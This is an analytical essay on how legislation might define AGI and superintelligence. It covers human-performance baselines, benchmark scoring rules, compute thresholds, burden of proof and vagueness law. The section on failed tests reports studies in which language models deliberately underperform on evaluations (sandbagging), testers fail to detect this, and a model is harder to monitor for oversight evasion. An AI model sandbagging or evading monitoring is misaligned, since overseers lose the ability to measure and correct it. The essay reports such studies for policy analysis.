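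Section 1535 doesn't require any of this, but it does require the Deputy Secretary to publish the unclassified part of the report. The committee could put its definition on the first page.

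## Human performance as a legal threshold

If the Pentagon's committee writes its own definition of AGI, it will probably compare AI with people, as most drafters have done. Their human-equivalence clauses look almost interchangeable:

| Text | Comparison with people | What the clause does |
|---|---|---|
| S. 2604 | Potential to match or exceed human intelligence "across most cognitive tasks" | Defines AGI |
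| S. 2938 | Can match or exceed human cognitive performance "across most domains or tasks" | Gives one of three traits that together define superintelligence |
| Sanders–Casar summary | Matches or exceeds human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks" | Forms part of the definition of superintelligence |
| S. 5493, as introduced | Exceeds human performance in most domains or tasks | Gives one of two alternative tests for superintelligence |

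A system that beats people at 30 of 100 cognitive tasks, equals them at 35 and does worse at the rest is AGI under U.S. Senate bill S. 2604. Under S. 2938, the same 65 tasks satisfy the human comparison, so the system is superintelligence if it can also work alone for long stretches and change itself in ways that might defeat human control. It is very likely superintelligence under the Sanders–Casar summary too. It isn't under the introduced version, at least by the human comparison, because it beats people at only 30 tasks.

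Three of the four texts refer to "domains or tasks", and counting domains can give a different answer from counting tasks. If 60 of 100 tasks are programming exercises, a system that can only program succeeds at most tasks but fails in almost every domain. The "or" seems to let a prosecutor choose whichever count helps the case. S. 2938 also specifies that the tasks include those related to "decisionmaking, learning, and adaptive behaviors", which may make those three compulsory.

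An official applying any of these clauses would have to choose the people, the tasks, the test conditions and a way of combining the results.

### Which people

Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues report in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) that specialists average about 70% on one set of graduate-level science questions, while leading models score 85–88%. Most adults would presumably do much worse than the specialists, so a model could score far above typical people and still below experts. A ban covers more systems if it sets a lower human standard. A legislature should therefore compare systems with experts if it wants to stop only extraordinary ones, or with ordinary adults if it wants to act early.

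Romero and colleagues would use the whole world's population as the standard. They grade the difficulty of a question by

*L* = −log<sub>*B*</sub>(*p*)

where *p* is the share of humanity that would answer correctly and *B* is a number they fit separately for each ability. If *B* is 10, a question that one person in ten can answer is at level 1, and a question that one in a thousand can answer is at level 3. A question that half of humanity can answer is only at level 0.3, so an "average human" clause based on this scale would set a very low bar.

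Nobody has given these tests to a representative sample of humanity. Romero and colleagues took results from school assessments and other public sources, and had a language model estimate how everyone else would do, allowing for age, education and how much people forget after leaving school. They checked the method by predicting a full sample's results from a subgroup's. The best version's errors were small, but the check covered only populations that had taken the tests. A defendant could fairly object that the human threshold relies on a language model's estimates.

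Researchers could recruit the representative adults that Burnell and colleagues want to use, but existing tests often use a stranger baseline. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025) recruited 517 people online and collected 20 attempts at each problem. The researchers thought differences between participants often reflected effort rather than ability, so they defined "human" performance as the 80th percentile on each problem, or roughly the fourth-best of the 20 attempts. A different person may come fourth on each problem, so this composite human could perform better overall than nearly every participant.

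The answer key can also be a problem. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) sampled 30 questions from each of nine published AI tests and gave them to 117 people. On average, participants agreed with the official answers 69.7% of the time. When they judged whether a remark was supportive, they agreed only 45% of the time, less often than if they had guessed. The official answer for the remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" is "unsupportive", but participants rated its supportiveness at 69 out of 100 on average.

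These nine tests mostly concern judgement, such as humour, irony and morals, so the results are no reason to distrust a mathematics test. But they matter for a clause that covers "most cognitive tasks", because those tasks surely include social judgement. A model that gives the official answer 80% of the time scores higher than the average participant, but it may only have learned the test-writers' taste.

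### Ten domains and one score

*A Definition of AGI* is the most detailed attempt to make the missing choices. In it, Hendrycks and colleagues turn their standard of a well-educated adult into a score. They take their list of abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists built by finding which test scores tend to rise and fall together. They divide cognition into ten domains, each worth 10%, and define AGI as a total score of 100%.

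| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, society, history, culture | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | From recognising letters to composing clear prose | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Unfamiliar problems, planning, other people's beliefs | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2% | 4% |
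| Long-term memory storage | Learning new things and keeping them | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling things fluently without inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Understanding and making images and video | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

These figures are now out of date. In August 2026 the website for *A Definition of AGI* still listed only these two models, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still uses the earlier paper's published scores. No official score for a newer model seems to have appeared. In a note attached to Khoja and Hiscott (2025), *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Adam Khoja, a co-author of *A Definition of AGI*, estimated a 50% chance of a score of at least 95% by the end of 2028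 and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

Hendrycks and colleagues set their standard, the well-educated adult, much higher than a college degree. They explain that a score of 100% represents someone who has mastered everything they test, and their sample questions cover the molecular geometry of sulfur tetrafluoride, the role of Iran's Guardian Council and the use of contrapposto in Greek sculpture. A system could therefore match a typical graduate and still fall well short of their definition of AGI. Burnell and colleagues object that earlier attempts to measure AGI, including this one, lack robust comparisons with human performance.

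The choice of domains is also debatable. The psychologist Kevin McGrew, another co-author, lists 16 broad abilities, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* traces the ten domains to that list. Hendrycks and colleagues dropped six physical or sensory abilities because they wanted to measure the mind rather than the quality of its sensors and limbs. But *A Definition of AGI* counts long-term storage and retrieval as two domains, while McGrew's list has a single entry for them. If they were one domain, with the same points available within it, GPT-5's average over nine domains would be about 61%, four points higher than its current score, without any change in what it can do.

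Burnell and colleagues' ten faculties include social cognition, which Hendrycks and colleagues spread across several domains. They leave out speed, which Burnell and colleagues think developers should measure separately. A highly capable but slow system would lose up to a tenth of its score under Hendrycks and colleagues' scheme, but nothing under Burnell and colleagues'.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a framework for judging claims about AGI, rates Hendrycks and colleagues' definition highly for specifying which people an AI is compared with. It finds the definition less clear about whether a system qualifies if it performs well only when prompted. Under a licensing law, the answer could determine whether an excellent chatbot that never acts unprompted counts as AGI.

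### Paid work

"Most cognitive tasks" might instead mean most paid desk work. Sarma and colleagues define AGI mainly by economically valuable work, as OpenAI's charter does. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on such work by giving them real freelance projects and counting how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. Dan Hendrycks worked on both this paper and *A Definition of AGI*, which gave GPT-5 a score of 57% in the same month.

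The scores can differ this much because a project combines abilities that a cognitive test measures separately. Suppose a project has ten steps, any mistake spoils it, and mistakes are independent. A system that gets each step right 70% of the time will deliver good work on only about 3% of projects (0.7<sup>10</sup>), compared with about 35% if it gets each step right 90% of the time. A modest gain on a cognitive test could therefore accompany a much larger gain in usable work.

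In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported scores on the Index of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Fable 5.2 is closer to human level than 41.3% suggests, because parity with professionals is probably nearer 50% than 100%. If two equally good professionals did every project and there were no ties, each would beat the other about half the time.

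The Index also compares AI systems with professionals. Most adults would do poorly at architectural drawing or animation, so Fable 5.2 may already be better than a typical person at most such projects. It would still fail a clause that required it to match professionals at most of them. The legislature must specify which people it means before anyone can use the Index to determine whether a system has reached "human performance."

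A law about unemployment should probably use a test of paid projects like this one, because Hendrycks and colleagues warn that their own score does not directly predict automation. But such a test is a poor basis for a ban meant to prevent loss of control, because paid projects reward specialised know-how and polish, which a dangerous system may lack.

### How the setup changes the score

The same model can be above or below human level depending on how somebody tests it. ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a test made of small, abstract video games. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The score for each level compares the number of moves the AI makes, *a*, with a human baseline, *h*:

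*S* = (*h* / *a*)²

The foundation caps the ratio at 1.15 and gives later levels more weight. Because the ratio is squared, an AI that needs twice as many moves as the baseline scores 25%, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. When the test came out in March 2026, the leading models all scored below 1%.

The foundation tested 486 members of the public, with ten people trying each game, and considered only games that at least two of the ten had finished. Its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games is true of people collectively, but as many as eight of the ten may have failed a particular game. The baseline is also better than a typical attempt, because the foundation ranks only the people who completed a level and uses the "upper-median" one, such as the third of five. Someone who finished every level with 20% more moves than the baseline would score 69%.

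The foundation's official tests use a short general prompt and no harness (extra software that helps a model keep track of its work and use tools). In early experiments, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% on one game without a harness and 97.1% with a Duke University harness that let it run code to search its earlier moves. On another game, it scored 0.0% with and without the harness. The researchers had designed their harnesses around three of the public games, and the foundation concluded that the results measured the researchers' ingenuity more than the model's general intelligence.

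In November 2026, the setup still made a large difference, even for much better models. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz quotes ARC Prize's results for GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models. His *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup. If a statute set the threshold at 75%, Fable 5.2 would exceed it on the standard setup, but Astra would exceed it only with the adapted software around the model. Astra's lower score is about what the person who made 20% too many moves would get, so even that result may be as good as many people's.

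The foundation has good reason to exclude special software, since it wants to know how well a model copes with something nobody prepared it for. A legislature worried about what a system can do has much less reason, because anyone who obtains the model can use the same software. For the legislature's purpose, evaluators should make a serious effort at elicitation, which means using prompts, tools or further training to bring out what a model can do. The game on which the Duke harness made no difference shows that one good setup isn't enough to establish a model's limits.

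The human baseline also depends on the conditions under which people played. ARC Prize paid players $5 for each game they solved but nothing extra for using few moves, although the score counts moves. If it had rewarded using few moves, the baseline might have been harder to beat. Players also had to stop after 30 minutes. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes that the score ignores internal computation, so an AI can reason for any length of time between moves. The paper's subtitle also attributes results on the test to perception rather than planning. ARC Prize disagrees, arguing that models could not have done so well with a harness if they couldn't read the screen.

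Some researchers let participants use AI in tests of human performance. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), the 420 participants could consult the internet and AI tools as long as they didn't rely on AI alone. This is realistic for office work, but it would be a strange basis for a legal threshold. The human score would rise as chatbots improved, and AI might never exceed "human performance" because the human could always ask it for the answer.

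A statute would also have to specify the settings used for testing. Hendrycks and colleagues tested GPT-5 in "Auto" mode and note that the model often takes a long time in "thinking" mode, which may help with reasoning but lowers its speed score. If testers could choose the best setting for each domain, they would report a total that no single setting can reach.

Many of these problems would be smaller if developers described their human tests properly. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, calls for developers to report how many people took part, their qualifications, how the testers recruited them, how long they had and what resources they could use. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025) compares three developers' reports from spring 2025 with the standard. All three developers included some of the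 recommended details, but many appeared inconsistently and a few appeared in none of the reports. A legislature could require these details without deciding what AGI is.

### Combining the scores

Suppose a system scores 95 in eight domains and 10 in the other two, and the people in the human baseline score 75 in every domain. Whether the system has reached human level depends on the rule:

| Rule | The system's result | Human level? |
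|---|---|---|
| The average is at least 75 | 78 | Yes |
| At least 75 in most domains | 8 of 10 | Yes |
| At least 75 in every domain | 8 of 10 | No |
| The geometric mean is at least 75 | 61 | No |
| The harmonic mean is at least 75 | 35 | No |

(The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root. The harmonic mean is ten divided by the sum of their reciprocals. Both penalise low scores, the harmonic mean more severely.)

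The bills that refer to "most domains" in effect use the second rule. This rule needs no weights, which removes one source of argument. But it ignores how badly a system fails in the remaining domains, so this system would get the same result if it scored zero in both.

The every-domain rule is closest to the ordinary meaning of "general", and it draws support from Burnell and colleagues' view that one serious weakness rules out human generality. But a deaf historian might do badly in auditory processing, and nobody would say she lacked general intelligence.

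Hendrycks and colleagues use the average and acknowledge its main fault, which is that a system could score 90% overall while scoring zero on long-term memory storage. They write that such a system would have a kind of amnesia. They describe their equal weights as one of many reasonable choices and recommend publishing the full profile of scores alongside the total.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, thinks the total itself is wrong, because averaging lets a strength in one domain make up for a failure in another. In people, a severe weakness in memory or reasoning limits everything else. Fourati therefore uses a family of averages:

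*M*<sub>*p*</sub> = ((*s*<sub>1</sub><sup>*p*</sup> + … + *s*<sub>*n*</sub><sup>*p*</sup>) / *n*)<sup>1/*p*</sup>

Here *s*<sub>1</sub> to *s*<sub>*n*</sub> are the domain scores, and *p* controls how far strengths can offset weaknesses. At *p* = 1 the formula gives the ordinary average. As *p* approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, at −1 it is the harmonic mean, and for very large negative values it approaches the lowest score. Fourati averages the results from *p* = −1 to *p* = 1, which lowers GPT-5's score from 58% (an earlier version of the published total) to 24%, and GPT-4's from 27% to 7%.

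The objection to a simple average is sound, but 24% is not a reliable alternative. GPT-5's zero for memory storage would make its geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with one in a million and gets 16%. Using 1% instead would give about 39%. Nobody can measure memory well enough to tell whether a model's true score is a millionth or a hundredth, so the final figure depends heavily on an arbitrary choice. Fourati also points out that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier puzzle test, where two versions of the model scored about 10% and 18%. This is weak support, because a percentage of puzzles solved and a percentage of adult cognition are different units.

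Hendrycks and colleagues don't seem to have replied to the criticism. Their recommendation to publish the profile addresses much of it for researchers, who can draw their own conclusions from the ten numbers. But a court has to reach a single verdict, so a statute would need a rule for deriving that verdict from the profile.

### Leaked questions and worn-out tests

Even when evaluators keep the questions private, a developer can have a model invent puzzles in the same style, solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the reasoning that worked. After millions of these, little in the real puzzles is new to the model. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that something like this happened with its first two tests, deliberately or not. When it checked Google's Gemini 3 on ARC-AGI-2, the model's reasoning used the test's own number-to-colour code, which the prompt had not mentioned.

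Hendrycks and colleagues suggest rephrasing the questions or replacing them with similar ones, since a model that has only memorised answers should then do worse. This might not catch a model that had practised on every variety of question. For similar reasons, the foundation made the private games in ARC-AGI-3 different from the public ones.

Tests also become outdated because models really do improve. ARC-AGI-1 lasted from 2019 to 2024. On ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, the winner of that year's competition scored 24%, and GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 95.8% by November 2026. Scores on the standard version of ARC-AGI-3 rose from below 1% to 79% in about eight months. The foundation describes the gap between AI and human intelligence as a moving target that requires new tests as AI advances.

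Sarma and colleagues recommend tests that add new questions every month, generate them during testing, or keep them under strict access controls. Each new edition would need a new human baseline. ARC Prize paid people at least $115 a session, so one session each for 486 people would cost about $56,000 before bonuses. Running a single frontier model through the full test also costs tens of thousands of dollars. A regulator could easily afford new baselines for short puzzles, but paying professionals to repeat whole freelance projects for every edition would be harder to afford.

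*A Definition of AGI* avoids much of the problem by specifying tasks instead of a fixed set of questions, so evaluators can use the best tests available at the time. Its authors accept that different people may then give the same system different scores. A definition like this should last longer than a benchmark, but whether a company's system meets it could depend on who does the grading.

### The case for a human standard

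The best argument for comparing AI with people is that the public and the sponsors of these bills have that comparison in mind. People who fear superintelligence fear a machine that can outwit people, and a limit of 10^26 operations is only a proxy for that. Human abilities also change slowly. Adults without AI will probably reason about as well in 2040 as they do now, whereas a compute threshold or a named benchmark can be out of date within a couple of years.

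The law already uses human comparisons. Courts routinely decide whether someone took reasonable care, without requiring percentiles or a representative sample. The AI LEAD Act, a bill from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would apply this standard to AI by making companies liable for harm if they failed to take reasonable care in designing a system or in providing instructions and warnings, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #64*.

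The reasonable care standard works because courts apply it to particular conduct after the event, when the circumstances are known. It also sets out how people ought to behave, so nobody has to measure how they actually behave. Whether an AI "matches or exceeds human performance in most domains" is a factual question about thousands of tasks, and a juror's experience of careful people helps little in answering it. The AI LEAD Act doesn't require courts to answer that question, because it applies the human standard to the company, which is made up of people.

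A human comparison is more practical for a single skill. Most jurors have some idea what it means for a car to drive anywhere a typically skilled person could, as J3016 requires at Level 5. For hacking, evaluators could test the system and professional security testers on the same network.

The general clauses clearly exclude a spam filter and would clearly include a system better than every expert at everything, but the best current models are borderline cases. They can beat specialists at science questions and still fall short of professionals on more than half of freelance projects. Defenders of the clauses can also point out that every legal category has borderline cases, but here those cases include the products that the law most needs to classify.

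A legislature could settle the open choices in a schedule to the act. The schedule might define AGI as a system that scores at least as well as the median adult with an upper secondary education in eight of ten listed domains on the 2027 edition of an official test. The system could use any publicly available software, while the adults would work without AI. Any official could apply this definition, and a company could test its model against it before release. But few people would recognise it as what they mean by AGI, and every added detail would weaken the claim that the law uses the term in its ordinary sense.

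## Deciding whether a system meets the definition

Even if a definition specifies the tasks, the comparison group and the pass mark, somebody still has to prove that a particular system meets it. American criminal law treats unclear wording and difficulty of proof as separate problems. In *United States v. Williams* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a statute is vague if it is unclear what the incriminating fact is, but not merely because that fact will sometimes be hard to prove. "Scores at least as well as the median adult in eight of ten domains" describes a clear fact, though a prosecutor might struggle to prove it.

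### Rules that apply before there is anything to test

A ban on development applies from the day training starts, when there is no system to test. Engineers can test saved copies of the model partway through training. They can also extrapolate from smaller models, but this predicts average performance much better than it predicts particular abilities such as hacking. If regulators wait for the finished model, the ability the ban was meant to prevent already exists, and somebody can use it inside the company or steal it.

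Existing official checks come late or depend on the developer's cooperation. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that the US government had requested no changes after reviewing the model. As Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, that review was voluntary and explicitly not a clearance, and the European Commission can use its evaluation powers only once a model is on the market.

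A compute threshold avoids the timing problem because engineers plan the computation in advance. For an ordinary language model the total is roughly

*C* ≈ 6*ND*

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. Each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model processes a token and about four more when training adjusts the model. A model with a trillion parameters that trains on 17 trillion tokens therefore uses about 10^26 operations.

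Officials could also check a developer's declared total of training operations against its chip purchases and electricity use. OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 graphics processors at a site in Texas, according to *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026). If each processor performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, which is plausible for recent chips, the cluster would pass 10^25 operations in about three days and 10^26 in about a month.

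The total computation used to train a model doesn't show what the model will be able to do. A threshold misses models that gain ability from more efficient training methods, as DeepSeek-V3 did, or from computation after training, as OpenAI's o1 did. It can also miss a small model trained on a large one's outputs, unless the law counts the computation that produced those outputs.

### The American and European thresholds

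S. 2938, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, covers any AI system that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. Its definition of a developer includes anyone "taking steps to initiate a training run" of such a system, but no system has been trained before the run, so the past tense makes it slightly unclear whether the bill covers planned runs. A court would probably read it as covering them, since the words about starting a run would otherwise have very little effect. The bill also covers anyone who owns or substantially modifies a covered system, so a company that bought one would have to join the testing programme.

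The Secretary of Energy may propose a replacement definition, which could be a capability test instead of another number. But adopting it would be about as hard as passing a new law, because the joint resolution approving it needs both chambers and the president's signature (or enough votes to override a veto). If the computation needed for a given ability halves every eight months, a system that needs 10^26 operations when the bill passes would need only 10^25 a little over two years later. The bill would then no longer cover it unless Congress had acted.

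The European AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which are defined by comparison with the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model reaches this threshold or the provider learns that it will.

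| | S. 2938 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^25 operations |
| Effect of crossing it | The developer must join the testing programme and hand over materials on request | The model presumptively falls in the tier with heavier duties |
| Escape for a large but harmless model | None | The provider may argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk |
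| Route for covering a dangerous smaller model | None, unless the definition changes | The Commission may designate it |
| Changing the threshold | A rule, plus a joint resolution of Congress | A Commission act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects |

A proposed change in the United States needs the legislature's approval, while one in Europe takes effect unless the legislature objects. Europe's arrangement suits a fast-moving technology better, but it also gives officials more power to extend the law to new companies.

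When the Commission designates a model, it has to consider the criteria in the Act's Annex XIII:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the amount of training computation, or signs of it such as cost and energy use
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
- benchmarks and evaluations, including adaptability to new tasks, autonomy and access to tools
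- reach in the European market, which the Act presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users
- the number of registered end users.

Only the benchmarks and evaluations measure ability directly. The parameters, data and computation are inputs to training, and the user counts measure how far harm might spread. A model that a laboratory used only for its own research would have no registered customers, so the case for designating it would have to rest on the other criteria.

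### Compute first, then tests

A mixed definition uses compute to select which models officials examine and capability tests to set their developers' duties. A legislature might require every model trained with more than 10^25 operations to be tested for hacking ability and for how much it helps people build weapons. Developers of high-scoring models would need strong security, while developers of low-scoring ones, such as a weather model, would have no further duties.

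This division of labour lets the legislature set a low compute threshold. A ban based on compute alone would prohibit a harmless model that exceeded the threshold, whereas a mixed definition would only require a round of testing, which costs little compared with training a frontier model. A lower threshold also catches efficient models that a higher one would miss. Officials would still need a power like the Commission's to designate the few dangerous models below the threshold.

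S. 2938 has both parts but doesn't connect them. The bill doesn't require developers to wait for the test results or act on them, and its ban on deployment applies only to release "outside the custody of the developer". A model that did alarmingly well at hacking could go on sale while the department wrote its report to Congress. That is defensible for a programme meant to gather evidence, but the bill doesn't yet regulate by capability.

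Microsoft and OpenAI have used a similar division in a contract, with numerical limits for what Microsoft might build in the future and human judgement for what OpenAI had already built. Microsoft (2025) described new terms under which its models would be subject to compute thresholds if it used OpenAI's intellectual property to develop AGI before OpenAI had declared AGI. An expert panel would judge whether OpenAI had reached AGI.

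### What a failed test proves

Suppose a tester sets a model the same hacking task 100 times and it fails every time. If the attempts are independent, the tester can find the highest success rate *p* that is still consistent with the result, at 95% confidence, from

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, or about 3% when *n* is 100. An attacker who made 100 attempts at that rate would succeed at least once about 95% of the time. Ruling out a success rate above one in 1,000 takes roughly 3,000 failures in a row, which is practical for a short puzzle but slow and expensive for an attack on a company network.

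Those failures also concern only one task and one setup. With added software around it, Opus 4.6 went from failing one ARC-AGI-3 game completely to playing it almost perfectly. A failed test therefore shows only what a particular team, with certain tools and a certain budget, couldn't get the model to do. S. 2938 partly sets a standard for how hard testers must try. Its tests must match or exceed the jailbreaking (getting round a model's safeguards) that officials expect in the real world, and the testers must have "expertise comparable to sophisticated malicious actors". The bill doesn't mention extra training or better tools, which might reveal abilities that the model doesn't otherwise show.

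A model may also do badly on a test on purpose. Meinke and colleagues (2024), in *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*, gave models arithmetic problems. In one version, the models could read that a high score would lead their developers to remove some of their abilities. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 99% when it had reason to do well and 34% when it had reason to do badly, and OpenAI's o1 fell from 82% to 62%. These are old models and the situation was artificial. Still, a law that bans models for scoring well creates much the same incentive, and models could learn about the law from news in their training text.

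*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor and colleagues, 2025) examined whether testers can detect models that deliberately underperform. One team prepared five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions, and another team tried to identify them but could not do so reliably. Further training on a single correct demonstration brought out the full ability of the underperforming models, but it sometimes raised the scores of the other models too.

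In court, a developer could argue that the extra training had taught the model a new skill. The argument would be weak if the training consisted of one demonstration, because a model that can break into company networks after a single example probably had most of the skill already. It would be much stronger after a month of intensive training on hacking.

Testers sometimes read a model's written reasoning to check whether a low score was deliberate, but this method may be getting less reliable. Fried reports that OpenAI acknowledged Astra was harder to monitor in tests of whether it could evade oversight. The company said the model still seemed to struggle to conceal the reasoning it needs for complex tasks, but called the decline in monitorability serious.

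A success is much stronger evidence than a failure. One properly documented success proves that the model can do the task under those conditions, though not how often. The burden of proof therefore matters a great deal. A prosecutor may have good evidence that a model can hack into a hardened network, but a developer who has to prove that its model can't will almost never have enough. In the case of OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra, the company first acted because it could not rule that level out. That is a sensible reason to delay a release, but it falls far short of proof beyond reasonable doubt that a model has reached the level.

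### Putting a price on "easily"

If a definition covers models that somebody "can easily" modify, testers need to know how hard to try. President Biden's 2023 order set no limit on cost or effort, and neither does S. 2938. A usable clause would state the testers' budget, time and skill, and what they start with. For example, it might cover any ability that five experienced engineers with the model's weights could bring out in 30 days using $500,000 of computing.

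If a drafter defined "easily" by a share of the original training computation, even a small share would be a very large amount for large models. One per cent of 10^26 operations is 10^24, about three times what OpenAI used to train GPT-3. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a model is treated as its provider if the modification takes more than a third of the original computation. That threshold may be reasonable for deciding who is responsible for a modified model, but it is far too high for defining "easily", since a third of 10^26 is over three times the Act's threshold for systemic risk.

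A fixed sum buys more as computing gets cheaper. If $500,000 buys twice as much in two years, a model that nobody has changed could come to meet the definition. That is appropriate for a rule about protecting a model from theft, because a thief could also buy more with the same money. It would be unfair in a ban on possession, so the statute should base the test on what the money could buy on a stated date.

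### Fair notice and the Sanders–Casar penalties

Under the US Constitution's guarantee of due process, courts can strike down a criminal law that doesn't give ordinary people fair notice of what it forbids, or that has so few standards that officials can enforce it arbitrarily. In *Connally v. General Construction Co.* (1926), the Supreme Court considered an Oklahoma law under which contractors could be imprisoned for paying less than the "current rate" of wages in the "locality". Employers paid several rates, and nobody could tell where the locality ended. The phrase "most domains or tasks" has a similar fault, because applying it requires counting domains or tasks, and it doesn't specify which ones to count.

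*Johnson v. United States* (2015) may be more relevant to S. 5493's rule on precursors. A federal law lengthened the sentences of people whose past crimes involved "a serious potential risk of physical injury". Judges had to apply this to an imagined ordinary version of the crime instead of what the defendant had done. The Court found the law too vague, but did not generally object to laws under which a jury judges the risk of real conduct. To decide whether a trait "could lead to" superintelligence, a court would likewise have to imagine a system's possible successors and estimate what they could do.

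S. 5493 is less exposed to this objection if any one of its six listed traits is enough to meet the definition. The bill would then give fairly clear notice, at least for hacking, but its defenders would have to accept that it outlaws many current models. They could instead argue that a trait counts only if it really could lead to superintelligence. That would spare more models, but a prison sentence would then depend on a forecast.

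The penalties give courts a reason to demand a clear definition. The *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary*, from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, lists prison terms of up to 20 years and a "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolving the business. Both would apply to attempts to violate or circumvent the bans, as well as to completed violations.

Reason reports that the criminal penalties also reach reckless violations. Requiring proof of a guilty state of mind can help save a vague law, because someone who knows he is doing wrong has less reason to complain about notice. In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court considered a law against drugs "substantially similar" to banned ones. The Court required prosecutors to prove that the defendant knew the drug was controlled or knew the features that made it illegal, and it relied partly on this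 requirement in rejecting the vagueness objection.

A recklessness standard protects a laboratory much less than a knowledge standard. A laboratory may know that its model writes research code and suspect that this amounts to "greatly" accelerating AI research. If the law requires only that the laboratory was aware of that possibility and went ahead, its doubt about what the vague wording covers becomes evidence against it. A careful judge might separate doubt about the facts (how much the model speeds up research) from doubt about the law (how much is "greatly"), but jurors would hear about both from the same internal emails and might not separate them.

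A court probably wouldn't strike down the whole act for vagueness. Under *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), a defendant whose conduct a law clearly covers usually can't argue that the law is vague as applied to others. A laboratory whose model had broken into hardened networks would therefore have trouble challenging the hacking entry as vague. A shop prosecuted for a recommendation system that retrains itself each night would have a much better case that the law is vague as applied to it.

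The same decision counts the chance to ask officials for clarification in a law's favour. Congress could require the new Department of Artificial Intelligence to answer developers' questions within, say, 60 days, and bar it from recommending prosecution of anyone who relied on the answer. This would remove much of the unfairness for existing models. For a planned model, officials would have only the training plan and a forecast, which is no more information than the developer has.

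### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

OpenAI and Microsoft made large sums depend on whether AGI had arrived, and they repeatedly changed the test for it. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the changes through the companies' announcements and press reports.

| Date | How the companies would recognise AGI | What depended on it |
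|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI announced that it would license "pre-AGI technologies", and its charter defined AGI by economically valuable work | Microsoft's commercial rights |
| 2023, as reported in December 2024 | OpenAI has systems able to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion | Microsoft's commercial rights |
| October 2025 | OpenAI declares AGI and an independent expert panel verifies it | Payments to Microsoft, the exclusivity of its cloud service and some of its rights to OpenAI's research |
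| April 2026 | The announced terms contain no AGI test | Nothing in the announced terms |

Accountants can check profits, but the reported profit test required only the ability to generate them, so the companies could still have argued about a forecast. The test also had little to do with intelligence, since a modest system with many subscribers might pass it.

The panel was a better way to handle a conflict of interest. Under the October terms, OpenAI would have shared revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, so OpenAI had a reason to declare it early and Microsoft had a reason to dispute the claim. In its announcement, Microsoft did not name the panel's members or explain who would choose them, what evidence they would see or how long they would have. The companies also made less depend on the panel's verdict. Microsoft's rights to models and products would run to 2032 whether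 or not AGI arrived, and its rights to confidential research methods would end in 2030 at the latest.

In February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said that the contract's definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether it had been achieved were unchanged. They amended the agreement two months later. OpenAI (2026) announced that Microsoft would have a non-exclusive licence until 2032, and that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison infers from this phrase that the AGI clause no longer applies, and notes that The Verge reached the same conclusion. Neither company has published the contract, but the inference looks right, at least for the payments. OpenAI does not seem to have asked the panel for a verdict before the amendment.

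The companies avoided the problem by replacing a judgement about AGI with dates. A legislature can also use dates for some purposes, such as ending a moratorium after five years unless lawmakers renew it, but not for a ban on superintelligence, because nobody knows when the danger will arrive.

### Astra and the developer as judge

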